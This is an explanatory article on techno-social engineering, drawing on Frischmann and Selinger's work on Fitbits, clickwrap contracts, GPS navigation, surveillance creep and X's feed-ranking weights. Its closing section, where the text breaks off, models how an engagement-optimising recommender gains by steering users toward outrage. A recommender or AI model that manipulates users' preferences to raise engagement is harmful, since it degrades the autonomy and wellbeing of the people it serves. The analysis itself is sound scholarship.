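# Techno-social engineering: how digital environments shape behaviour, and whether that is control

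## What is techno-social engineering, and who developed the idea?

Techno-social engineering refers to how technologies and social forces together shape the way people think, perceive and act. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, developed the idea in a series of articles and then at length in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). They apply it mostly to digital technology, such as smartphones, social media, online contracts, fitness trackers and homes full of sensors. They worry that these technologies make life easier but also make people more predictable and easier to program.

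### The tracker and the journal

Oral Roberts University, an evangelical university in Tulsa, Oklahoma, has had a fitness requirement since it opened in 1965. Students used to log their "aerobics points" by hand in a journal. In the autumn of 2015 the university began moving incoming students to the Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps and measures heart rate. The band sent its readings to the electronic gradebook, as Oral Roberts University (2016) explained in a statement. Students had to reach 150 minutes of raised heart rate a week, and the tracked activity counted for up to 20 percent of the physical education grade. Because students take physical education every semester, they could expect to wear the band for their whole degree.

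The press noticed in early 2016, and an argument about privacy followed. Accounts differ on how compulsory the scheme was. *This University Is Making its Students Wear Fitbits* (Addady, 2016) reported that it was mandatory for all incoming students, while the university's statement refers to an "option". According to *Not All Oral Roberts Students Need To Wear Fitbits*, in International Business Times, students could opt out in exchange for a slightly lower grade, and the university collected only daily steps and weekly active minutes. A technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found it "a little bit on the creepy side" but not much of a threat. The argument died down, but a course syllabus from Oral Roberts University (2021) still lists a Fitbit as required material.

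The Fitbit gathers numbers that the university had always gathered, but more efficiently. Frischmann and Selinger think the change matters for a reason besides privacy, which they explain using what the psychologist James Gibson called an *affordance*, a possibility for action that an object or environment offers the person using it. A chair affords sitting, and a journal affords a good deal of thinking. A student who jogs for 21 minutes has to decide whether to write 21, round down to 20, or claim 25 or even 30. Because she knows an instructor will read the entry, she also has to consider how she wants to come across and whether she is willing to lie. With the Fitbit, she doesn't face these questions. Frischmann and Selinger think that small decisions like these exercise judgment and autonomy, and they would accept some fibbing to keep them.

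The tracker also changes who handles the data. A journal goes straight from student to university, whereas Fitbit data pass through a company and perhaps its business partners. The tracker changes the *default* too, which is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. People tend to stay with a default out of inertia, and Frischmann and Selinger suggest this tendency is stronger when an authority such as a school has chosen it. Students also get used to wearing a device that reports on them, which may make them more willing to accept one from an employer or an insurer.

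These points are not equally well supported. The data clearly do take a new route. The case for the journal is plausible but relies on indirect evidence, mainly studies in which students who took notes by hand understood more than students who typed. A student could also make up a week of runs on Sunday night without reflecting on anything. Frischmann and Selinger call their claim that trackers make people more tolerant of surveillance a hypothesis that needs empirical testing. Their recommendation is fairly modest. They would keep the tracker and have students also write about the data in a journal.

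### What the term means

Frischmann and Selinger define techno-social engineering as processes in which "technologies and social forces align and impact how we think, perceive, and act". The social forces include rules, institutions and habits as well as peer pressure. Frischmann (2016), in *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off*, counts law and social institutions as tools alongside devices, and adds that technologies are always social. A Fitbit shows why the alignment matters. Alone, it is a pedometer with some extra features, but combined with a compulsory course, a grade and a dormitory full of people wearing the same thing, it starts to organise a student's week.

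The last part of the definition covers effects well beyond outward behaviour. In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, Selinger listed emotions, preferences, character and willpower among the things at stake.

This definition is very broad and covers schools, churches and traffic lights. The breadth is deliberate, since Frischmann regards techno-social engineering as inevitable in any civilisation and, in the abstract, neutral in value. As a result, calling something techno-social engineering gives almost no indication of whether anyone should object to it. For that, Frischmann and Selinger need further arguments, including a test of whether people in a given setting behave like simple machines and a case for treating design as a form of control.

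Frischmann and Selinger chose "engineer" over "influence", "shape", "construct" and "manipulate", though they concede that all of these are close in meaning. They chose it because engineers design and use tools to achieve chosen ends, and because the word invites a comparison between designing an environment and designing the people who live in it. Frischmann, who considers "engineering" "neutral yet purposive", explains more fully why they rejected "manipulation". That word usually implies something covert, with an ulterior motive, but an environment could work on people's beliefs and preferences openly, every day, and still leave them more robotic. The word also leads critics to ask about procedure, such as whether people consented and could opt out. Those questions are reasonable, but someone can answer yes to both without asking whether the result is good for anybody.

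The word "engineering" is a slightly awkward fit because it implies a purpose, and Frischmann and Selinger make no claim about what the designers of online contracts intended. They suggest that the "I agree" button may have become a tool for conditioning people just because companies kept optimising it. Frischmann's distinction between engineers and tool users helps a little. Fitbit's engineers built a consumer gadget, and a university then used it on its students. Both could help make a generation comfortable with surveillance without intending to. On the most charitable reading, "engineering" means that people built the tools for some purpose, which may or may not have included their effects on users.

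Techno-social engineering differs from the two established meanings of "social engineering." In computer security, social engineering means tricking a person into giving up information or access, for instance by phoning an employee and posing as the IT department. That kind of deception ends once the attacker has the information or access, whereas techno-social engineering requires no lie and usually works by repetition.

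In politics, social engineering means a deliberate attempt by a government or other authority to change how a population lives or what it values. This sense is close to techno-social engineering. Frischmann and Selinger use the phrase "social engineering" in roughly this sense for an American school district that gave activity watches to young children, including the first-grade son of one of the two writers. The officials openly wanted to change attitudes to exercise but, according to Frischmann and Selinger, had not considered that the children would also learn to accept a device that monitored them around the clock. Techno-social engineering includes both the planned effect and the overlooked one. The boundary between the two terms is not clear, though, and Frischmann (2021), in *Nudging Humans*, describes one of his main targets as a "social engineering agenda".

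### An old practice and a new scale

Frischmann and Selinger argue that techno-social engineering began long before computers. They call it a constant in human history, and Frischmann told The Economist, in *Is technology re-engineering humanity?*, that civilisations have been re-engineering humanity for millennia. One of their examples is the clock, which led people to eat at set times rather than when they were hungry. Worries about such changes are also old. In a short piece on the website of Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, they recall Socrates' fear that writing would ruin human memory.

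They think the scale and scope have changed. Frischmann describes the new techniques as "fine-grained, hyper-personalized, ubiquitous, continuous and environmental". A tracker records a heart rate throughout the day, whereas a gym teacher saw only one lesson. Software can adapt to one person's history and predicted behaviour. Networked sensors are in phones, clothes, cars and kitchens, so there are fewer places to get away from them. The monitoring also continues after school or work ends. The district with the activity watches asked children to keep them on for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. Because the technology is part of the surroundings, people don't encounter it as a message they can consider and reject.

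It is hard to say how much of this is unprecedented. Frischmann writes only that he suspects it has accelerated over recent decades, and he offers no measurement. Monasteries also shaped monks continuously through their surroundings. But the monastery bell rang the same for everyone, so large-scale personalisation seems the most likely part to be new.

A related question is who does the engineering. In *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a largely sympathetic review of Frischmann and Selinger, Riggio (2018) takes the core theme to be social engineering in the interests of "oligarchic corporate elites". Much of what Frischmann and Selinger write about Amazon and Facebook supports this reading. But they also call the split between "us" and "them" an ideological trap, because people buy the devices, wear them and put them on their children. Their two opening cases concern a university and a school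 district that both meant well.

### From a Turing test to a book

Frischmann, then at Cardozo School of Law in New York, set out the idea in 2014 in *Human-Focused Turing Tests*. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a machine that could pass for a human in conversation might count as intelligent. Frischmann turned the test around and asked when humans become indistinguishable from machines. He looked at four abilities: arithmetic, generating random numbers, common sense and rationality. He argued that only the last two bear on what it is to be human, since a person who multiplied like a calculator would be no less human.

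The second half of that paper is about nudging, a policy programme that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous. *Choice architecture* is the arrangement of options, defaults and prompts within which someone decides. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or much changing the incentives. A school cafeteria nudges children towards fruit by putting it in an attractive bowl near the start of the line while still offering chips. By this definition the Oral Roberts scheme is at best a doubtful case, because students who opted out lost part of their grade. The activity watches are doubtful for another reason, which is that participation was the default and a parent who wanted out had to disappoint an excited child and then explain the decision to the school.

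In a 2014 paper, Frischmann argued that institutions assess nudges one at a time and never assess the overall path their decisions create. He also regards "nudging" as a more palatable name for techno-social engineering. Defenders can reply that the milder name reflects a real difference, since Sunstein restricts the term to "low-cost, choice-preserving" measures such as disclosure rules and simplification. Frischmann grants in the same paper that such measures tend to be more transparent.

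Two articles followed in 2016. In *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans*, Frischmann called the problem constitutional with a small "c", meaning that it concerns what sort of people a society wants its members to be. He thought that privacy scholars came closest to the subject, but that most stopped at data collection and consent. In a footnote, he announced a book with Selinger titled *Being Human in the Twenty-First Century*.

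The two wrote the other article, *Utopia?* (2016), together. In it they imagine a world that runs entirely on three ideas. The first is exchange without transaction costs, which the economist Ronald Coase meant as a baseline for comparison and others mistook for a goal. The second is Frederick Taylor's perfectly managed labour, and the third is the philosopher Robert Nozick's machine that could supply any experience a person wanted. They then ask how such a world would make large numbers of people happy at the lowest cost, and answer that it would teach them to expect very little. By the time the book appeared in April 2018, its title had changed to *Re-Engineering Humanity* and this "cheap bliss" had become one of its main themes.

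### Taylorism and instrumental reason

Of those three thinkers, Taylor matters most for the concept. As a young shop foreman in the late nineteenth century, he concluded that factories wasted labour, partly because workers had poor incentives and partly because managers knew little about the work. He and his followers timed workers with stopwatches, broke each job into its smallest tasks and reorganised it to get more out of every hour. Taylor sometimes offered a man far more than the going wage to find out how much he could do. He called the system scientific management, now better known as *Taylorism*.

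Henry Ford's assembly line went further by bringing the work to the worker and setting the pace, so the layout of the building replaced many of a foreman's orders. Frischmann and Selinger are most interested in how managers controlled people by rebuilding the place they worked in. They quote Taylor's biographer Robert Kanigel, who wrote that after Taylor and Ford most jobs needed "less brains, less muscle, less independence". In *Utopia?* they say that such factories produced machine-like humans as well as goods.

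Taylor's critics objected that his science was often guesswork, and Frischmann and Selinger agree that he relied on his own judgment where he lacked data. Cameras and computers have since filled many of those gaps. His approach has also spread to schools, hospitals and, they argue, consumers. In the interview with Solove, Selinger gives the example of web designers, who study eye movements and click rates much as Taylor's men studied workers' motions. Over time, designers have reduced agreeing to a contract to a scroll and a click. The comparison with Taylor is convincing on method but less so on power, since his workers could lose their jobs and a visitor to a website can often just leave.

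The other older idea is a criticism of *instrumental reason*, which means looking for the best means to a goal while taking the goal for granted. Frischmann and Selinger draw mainly on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He argues that computers can solve only problems that are "comprehensible in the language of computation", but people who admire computers begin to assume that every problem is of this kind. Justice is a problem of a different kind, because somebody has to decide what counts as fair before there is anything to calculate. More computing power also doesn't fix a bad method, just as using a computer to cast horoscopes faster doesn't make astrology any truer.

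The Fitbit shows how the two ideas connect. Oral Roberts University says that it educates the whole person, "spirit, mind and body". A wristband can count steps and active minutes, and once these feed automatically into a gradebook, it becomes tempting to treat them as the purpose of the course. Frischmann and Selinger think Weizenbaum's account leaves out Taylor, who treated human work as a quantity to optimise before there were computers.

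### The vocabulary of digital design

In debates about online services, a *dark pattern* is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a subscription may take one click to start but a phone call to cancel. *Addictive design* means features that encourage compulsive or prolonged use, such as infinite scroll (a page that never reaches a bottom), autoplay and notifications. It need not deceive anyone, since a user may understand why the next video has started and still watch it.

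A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed or suggested films on a streaming service, by predicting how that user will respond. Platforms often try to increase *engagement*, which means measured user activity such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Weizenbaum's worry applies fairly directly here, because engagement is easy to count, but an hour of videos that someone regrets counts as much as an hour that someone enjoyed.

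Companies find out which design produces more of the behaviour they want by running *A/B tests*, experiments that show users different versions at random and compare what they do. Half might see a red button and half a green one, and the company keeps whichever gets more clicks. Taylor had to stand beside a worker with a stopwatch, where the worker could see him, but a platform can run its comparison on millions of people at once, most of whom don't know there is another version.

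## How does a designed environment train people without forcing them?

Much of what Frischmann and Selinger describe would work without A/B tests, which help a company find the design that gets the most clicks. A button that looks the same to every user can shape behaviour if people see it often enough. Their main examples are the "I agree" button, satellite navigation and wearable trackers. In each case people accept something useful that they could, at least in principle, refuse. The training, if that is the right word, comes from repetition and from how minor each step seems.

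### Why almost nobody reads the terms

Someone who installs an app usually sees a button marked "I agree" and a link to the terms. She enters a binding contract by clicking the button, whether or not she opens the link. Researchers call this arrangement a *clickwrap*. It began with boxed software, which would not install until the buyer clicked to accept a licence. Courts have generally upheld such contracts, because they ask whether a person's behaviour reasonably looks like agreement, and a click leaves a clear record.

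The law sets some limits. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an American appeals court held that visitors to a download page could not reasonably have known about the licence terms, because they had to scroll down to the next screen to see any reference to them. According to Frischmann and Selinger, designers responded to this and similar rulings by making the notice more conspicuous and removing clutter around the download button. Companies therefore have a legal reason to tell users that terms exist, but little reason to get anyone to read them.

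Reading online contracts is rarely worth the trouble. Users can't negotiate, so they have to accept all the terms or go without the service. The terms are also long, partly because an extra page costs the company almost nothing online. The law professor Randy Barnett compares signing such a contract to promising to do whatever someone has written inside a sealed envelope. Frischmann and Selinger agree that clicking straight through is rational, but they object that designers and lawyers have built a setting in which it makes no sense to stop and think.

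*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how often people read licence terms in ordinary life. It used a month of web browsing by 45,091 households to study visits to 66 companies that sold software online. Only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second. The 2014 version, which covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies, found much the same. Most of the few who opened a licence read only a small part of it. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the terms are easy to find, and that the obstacle is reading and understanding them.

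Bakos and colleagues were testing a common defence of standard contracts. If enough buyers read the terms, and a seller can't tell these buyers from the rest, the seller has to offer everyone decent terms. In one well-known numerical example, about a third of buyers have to be informed for this to happen. With one or two readers in a thousand, they estimate that a software company would do better to lose all of those readers than to offer a single buyer-friendly term, such as maintenance and support. They don't conclude that the terms must be unfair, because a company may still worry about its reputation.

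In experiments, people read a little more, but still not much. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, describe two tests with NameDrop, a fictitious social network. In the first, 74 percent of 543 undergraduates agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then had to pass through the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read. Half of the students spent 14 seconds or less on them. According to the original study, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 98 percent of the students missed clauses in the terms about sharing data with the National Security Agency and handing over a first-born child.

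The second test, in June 2017, involved 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Older people say they care about privacy, and in one survey 65 percent of those over 50 said they read privacy policies. Yet 77.6 percent of the participants skipped NameDrop's policy. It allowed the company to switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time, and 91.4 percent accepted it. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4 percent accepted those too. Reading both documents would have taken roughly 42 to 71 minutes.

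These participants had less reason than usual to be careful, since they thought they were reviewing a new site and knew they could delete the account afterwards. That can't explain the behaviour of the software shoppers, who were spending their own money and read even less. Layout may also matter. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite an experiment by Nili Steinfeld in which almost 80 percent of 64 people ticked the box without following the link, while those who saw a 451-word policy directly on the screen spent close to a minute looking at it. Obar argues in ProMarket that service providers share the blame for what users don't read, because the clickwrap helps people hurry past.

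### From a reasonable choice to a habit

Frischmann and Selinger argue that accepting online contracts without reading them starts as a choice but becomes a reflex after thousands of repetitions. Web designers try to reduce *interaction cost*, the effort a visitor spends on things like reading, scrolling and typing to reach a goal. A clickwrap contract, which a person accepts by clicking a button, takes almost no effort beyond the click. She has to click to get something she wants, the same click works every time, and nothing bad happens straight away. The law professor Margaret Radin, whom they quote, observes that people who have accepted standard terms many times without harm will keep accepting them. Frischmann and Selinger say that by then people are behaving like simple machines, which follow a program and are fully predictable.

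The habit can then outlast the situation in which it made sense. The same button has moved from websites to phone apps and televisions. A television may have a microphone and stands in a room that other people use, so its owner has more reason to think before agreeing. But if she opens the privacy policy and sees "1/50" at the bottom of the screen, she will probably give up and press the back button.

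One objection is that people have never read their contracts, even for mortgages. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a person signing a mortgage at least thinks about the price. Online services often appear to be free, but users give up data and legal rights in the terms they don't read. This is a good reply for free services, but it is weaker for expensive online purchases, where Frischmann and Selinger accept that buyers probably do deliberate.

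Another objection is that people have a sensible policy of trusting courts, journalists and other customers to catch the worst terms. Frischmann and Selinger say this was their first reaction. They came to doubt it because people who claim to have such a policy can't say when they adopted it, and because the design leaves them hardly any other option. But people can have a good policy without remembering how it began, much as most people trust lifts without ever having decided to. Bakos and colleagues also found that shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the product was somewhat suspicious, such as freeware, which is a small sign of judgment. Only a tiny minority opened any licence, though, so this is weak evidence about everyone else.

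The larger claim, that clicking through online contracts makes people less thoughtful in other parts of life, remains a hypothesis. The reading studies show that people click without reading, but they didn't measure whether the clicking changed how people behaved elsewhere. Frischmann and Selinger found few published studies of how designers build contract pages and relied partly on informal conversations with people in the business. They flag many of their claims as questions for empirical research.

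Riggio thinks the analysis also leaves out why people treat an unread contract as binding. He would look for the answer in the tradition of political philosophy, from John Locke to John Rawls, in which agreement is the source of legitimacy. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts that sellers obtained by fraud. The studies provide some evidence that clauses consumers had not read when they signed still had a significant and harmful psychological effect on them later.

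### Who chooses the route?

Frischmann and Selinger use *outsourcing* to mean handing over any physical, mental, emotional or moral work to someone else, often through a device. Their standard example is GPS navigation. A driver who follows spoken directions doesn't have to plan a route or look for landmarks. She saves effort, but takes less part in the journey and understands less about how she got there. If she does this every day, she may come to depend on the device and lose some of her skill at finding her own way.

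Their more unusual point, about the company behind the device, starts from a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a tool can literally be part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If a process would count as thinking inside his head, they said, it should also count as thinking when it happens in the notebook. To qualify, the tool must be reliably available and easy to consult, and its owner must trust it more or less automatically and have consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. GPS navigation meets all of these conditions except, arguably, the last.

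Frischmann and Selinger accept the theory for the sake of argument and then ask who is doing the thinking. Otto's notebook gives nobody else access to his mind. With navigation software, a company decides which routes to offer and in what order, and it can keep changing the software after a driver has learned to trust it. When the driver makes the software part of her thinking, the company's decisions become part of her thinking too. The automatic trust that qualifies the software as part of her mind also makes her unlikely to check those decisions.

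They give two examples from their own driving. One noticed that he sped up when the device showed his speed and remaining journey time, because he could see how much sooner he might arrive. This could happen without anyone intending it. The other used an app that sometimes sent him along odd stretches of road early in the morning, when there was no traffic and he could see a shorter way. After talking to several taxi drivers, he concluded that the app was probably using him to collect data. This is only a guess, but drivers have no easy way to find out whether a route serves them or the company. They also expect marketers to want routes that bring customers closer to shops.

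Clark answers this kind of worry by arguing that people have always shared work with their surroundings, through clothes, cooking and writing, and that doing so "implies no real loss of control". In his view, the conscious mind never had more than gentle, indirect control. A printed map also has a maker who decides what to put on it, but the mapmaker can't see where the driver is or redraw the map while she is using it. Frischmann and Selinger therefore limit their claim to networked tools that someone else owns and controls.

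An experiment in Germany suggests how far outsourcing could go. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, steered students through a park by sending an electric current into a leg muscle, which turned them left or right. He hoped to free pedestrians from staring at maps on their phones, but he told the magazine Wired that most of his volunteers wanted to use that freedom to check their email. Frischmann and Selinger expect employers to ask for more work once they know people have time for it. Riggio fears that the same will happen to commuters in self-driving cars.

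Outsourcing can be reversed. The United States Navy stopped teaching its sailors to navigate by the stars and started again about a decade later, because an enemy could jam the GPS signal or shoot down the satellites. But a commuter has much less reason than a navy to prepare for losing the signal.

### How surveillance spreads

Engineers call it *function creep* when a tool made for one purpose ends up serving another. The American driving licence began as proof that someone could legally drive, then became the usual way to prove one's age in a bar, and later part of airport security. *Surveillance creep* is the same process applied to monitoring. An organisation may start monitoring people in a new place, collect a new kind of data or find a new use for data it already has. Frischmann and Selinger add that the people being monitored also change, as they gradually get used to it.

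The school activity watches show how this might begin. The district wanted to measure the effect of a $1.5 million physical education grant, so it picked groups of students at random to wear the watches. Its letter to parents did not mention any way to opt out. One of the two writers has described how his son came home announcing that he had won. The father wrote to the superintendent about a "child surveillance program", a phrase nobody there had used before, and it made people think about monitoring at bath time and bedtime. But the discussion then turned to disclosure and consent, and very little changed.

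Beyond the question of consent, the father objected that the watches taught a "hidden curriculum" of getting used to surveillance, which the children may well meet again at work. Frischmann and Selinger cite a count of more than 70 large American companies with programmes similar to the one at Oral Roberts University. To show how one step can lead to the next, they imagine a school board that wants to add brain-activity sensors so that teachers can see who is paying attention. The board starts with the pupils who have already worn the watches, because they and their parents are the least likely to object.

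*Techno-social engineering creep* is their broader term, which also covers the spread of outsourcing, automatic contracts and nudges. These tend to reinforce one another. For example, a user who clicks "I agree" lets a company collect data, which the company can use to decide what to prompt the user to do next. The process speeds up through what they call *engineered complacency*, in which people have learned from their surroundings not to question new technology. This happens without anyone planning it if each new device resembles the last one and the last one seemed harmless.

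Richard Thaler, the economist behind nudging, calls slippery slope arguments "slope-mongering", because anyone can predict that a small step will lead to disaster. He would judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger agree that many slippery slope arguments are bad, but they think a good one can explain why each step leads to the next. In their example, people would probably have rejected an app that showed friends their location if it had been the first GPS product, but car navigation came first and got them used to sharing where they were. Judging each product separately would miss that the first changes how people judge the second.

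That is a fair answer to Thaler, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is, and creep sometimes fails. When Google released glasses with a built-in camera, some people who had lived with camera phones for years got so angry that they called the wearers "Glassholes". The parents in the school district were also still disturbed once someone used the word "surveillance". Riggio objects that the image of a slope makes the process look like gravity and hides the companies that profit from it. He prefers to say that these companies build a "path of least resistance", which people take because it is easy but can still leave.

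### The techno-social dilemma

Frischmann and Selinger explain why people keep adopting these technologies, even if the results are bad, with the *techno-social dilemma*, in which individually reasonable choices to adopt technology add up to a result that harms everyone. They base it on the *tragedy of the commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's story about herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra sheep but bears only a fraction of the damage from its grazing, so they all keep adding sheep until the pasture is ruined.

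Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people can each adopt a wearable device. Each device benefits its owner by 5 and harms each of the 1,000 people, including the owner, by 0.01, perhaps by making it a little easier for employers to expect everyone to wear one. Whatever the others do, adopting leaves a person better off by 5 − 0.01 = 4.99. But if everyone adopts, each person bears 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in harm and ends up with 5 − 10 = −5.

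| Number of adopters | Result for each adopter | Result for each non-adopter | Total for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.99 | −0.01 | −5 |
| 500 | 0 | −5 | −2,500 |
| 999 | −4.99 | −9.99 | −4,995 |
| 1,000 | −5 | – | −5,000 |

Every adoption lowers the total by 5, even the first, although early adopters do well. Once all 1,000 people own the device, each would be better off if nobody did. Yet anyone who gives it up alone falls from −5 to −9.99, because she loses the benefit and still bears the costs the others impose. An owner in this position may sincerely say that she couldn't manage without it.

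The model assumes that everyone gains and suffers equally, that the costs add up, and that people decide separately. It also assumes that benefits and costs can be measured on one scale, which is awkward for writers who doubt that everything important can be computed. Above all, the result depends on the size of the cost. If each adoption cost everyone 0.004 instead of 0.01, universal adoption would leave each person with a gain of 1, and there would be no dilemma. The break-even point is 0.005. Nobody has measured the corresponding cost for activity watches or "I agree" buttons, so the model shows only that such a trap is possible.

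Frischmann and Selinger apply the idea to online contracts. They argue that the dilemma would remain even if the terms of every contract were fair, because the harm is the gradual loss of autonomy, which lies outside any single contract. The comparison with the pasture is loose here. Much of the harm from a clicking habit, if there is any, falls on the person who clicks, as with smoking, whereas the herder's sheep mostly damage the grazing of others. The herders also still want grass after it has gone, but people whose preferences have changed may not miss what they have lost, and so may never report the −5.

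Frischmann and Selinger also note that, unlike the herders in Hardin's story, people often can't tell whether someone is imposing the problem on them or they are just being short-sighted. Hardin's story has no company that designs the sheep and profits from each one. Even so, Frischmann and Selinger don't put all the blame on companies. They write that "We both herd ourselves and get herded by others," since users also bind themselves to terms without thinking.

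Users seem to share the responsibility with the company, but not equally. In the illustration, one person who refuses the device gives up 4.99 and spares the other 999 people a combined loss of 9.99, or about 0.01 each, which none of them would notice. A company that redesigns the device changes the result for all 1,000 people.

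## How do recommender systems and chatbots learn to steer their users?

The maker of a wearable device has to redesign it and ship it again to change how people use it, but a company that runs a ranked feed can change what millions of people see by editing a number in a configuration file. X, formerly Twitter, has published many of these numbers and much of the software that orders its "For You" feed.

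### From a pool of posts to a screen

X assembles the For You feed each time a user opens it. The documentation for its code describes two sources of posts (X, 2026). Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieving the closest matches. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the pool of candidate posts came to about 1,700 in the code X released in 2025. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

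Phoenix then estimates the probability that she will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, watch its video, follow or block its author, and so on. It does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, which takes in her past likes, replies and shares. X says it has removed all the hand-written features that used to describe what makes a post relevant. Nobody at the company has to decide that a particular user should see more football or more arguments, because the model learns this from what she did before.

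The next step combines the predictions into one score. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
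|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Quotes the post | 5 |
| Sends it in a direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Presses "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

X's weights are multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will react, not by the number of likes or reports a post already has. A report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 percent chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report takes away about 0.02. Some readers divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this.

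The software then adjusts the scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces a request through the August code, explains that posts from strangers keep 75 percent of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. The software then sorts the posts and selects 50. It shows only about 35, but selects extra because a later safety check may remove a few.

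Whatever the user does next goes into the history that Phoenix uses for its next predictions. The August release also includes the code that X uses to train Phoenix on these histories. Antipov reports that, according to comments in the code, a user's reaction mainly changes what X recommends to other people who behave in similar ways.

### What one weight can change

Suppose a feed ranks two posts only by how likely a user is to like or comment on them. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B has a 0.05 chance of each. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15, A scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35 and B scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.80, so B comes first. If the operator cuts the comment weight to 3, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.20, so A comes first. The operator has changed which post the user sees first by changing only the comment weight.

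| Weight of a comment (a like is 1) | Score of A | Score of B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.20 | A |
| 3.75 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | tie |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | B |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.80 | B |
| 27 | 0.47 | 1.40 | B |

The rows for 27 and 10 match X's ratios of reply weight to like weight in 2023 and August 2026. X cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 between those dates, but B ranks higher under both. Changing a weight reorders two posts only if the change crosses their break-even point, which is 3.75 here.

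Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, found something similar on a larger scale. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system, fitted a simulation to posts about the 2024 American election, and then replaced the system's weights with those from August 2026. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders (1 would mean they were identical). Larger changes did matter in the simulation, but mostly by turning the feed into something quite different, such as one that ranks posts only by how likely people are to quote them.

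Li and Gao looked for a way to reduce the reach of posts that link to unreliable sources. They think the problem comes from adding the predictions together, because many predicted quick likes and reposts can then make up for few predicted replies. They tested 2,083 sets of weights, and about three quarters widened the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources. They had more success with a rule that scales down a post's whole score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. Depending on how strict the rule was, it cut the unreliable posts' share of exposure by roughly 3 to 8 percent. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how real users would respond over several months.

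Their rule also treats a reply as a sign of reflection, which is questionable because people reply to things that make them angry. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user has chosen, and "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, and the ranking treats that engagement as interest. A rule that rewards predicted replies could therefore promote arguments along with thoughtful posts.

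Epstein and colleagues studied what the feed selects, not whether it changes anyone's values. Their finding also doesn't mean users would be happier with a feed that always agreed with them. They built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, and Epstein warns that it could echo people's tastes.

All of this assumes that X runs the code it published. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release, some 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release supplied many of the missing weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code. Platforms also change their weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter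 showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that in 2023 the published file of weights had already changed once soon after its release.

### When it pays to change the user

What people see can also change what they will respond to later. A system that counts results over a longer period can therefore gain by changing users' tastes, whereas the software described so far only had to discover fixed ones.

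Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feed shows people one item per round, either calm or outrage. They watch a calm item with probability 0.6, however many they have seen. They watch their first outrage item with probability 0.5, but being shown one raises the probability for the next to 0.8. Over two rounds, the feed can show four possible sequences.

| First item | Second item | Expected views |
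|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Calm | Outrage | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Outrage | Calm | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Outrage | Outrage | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |

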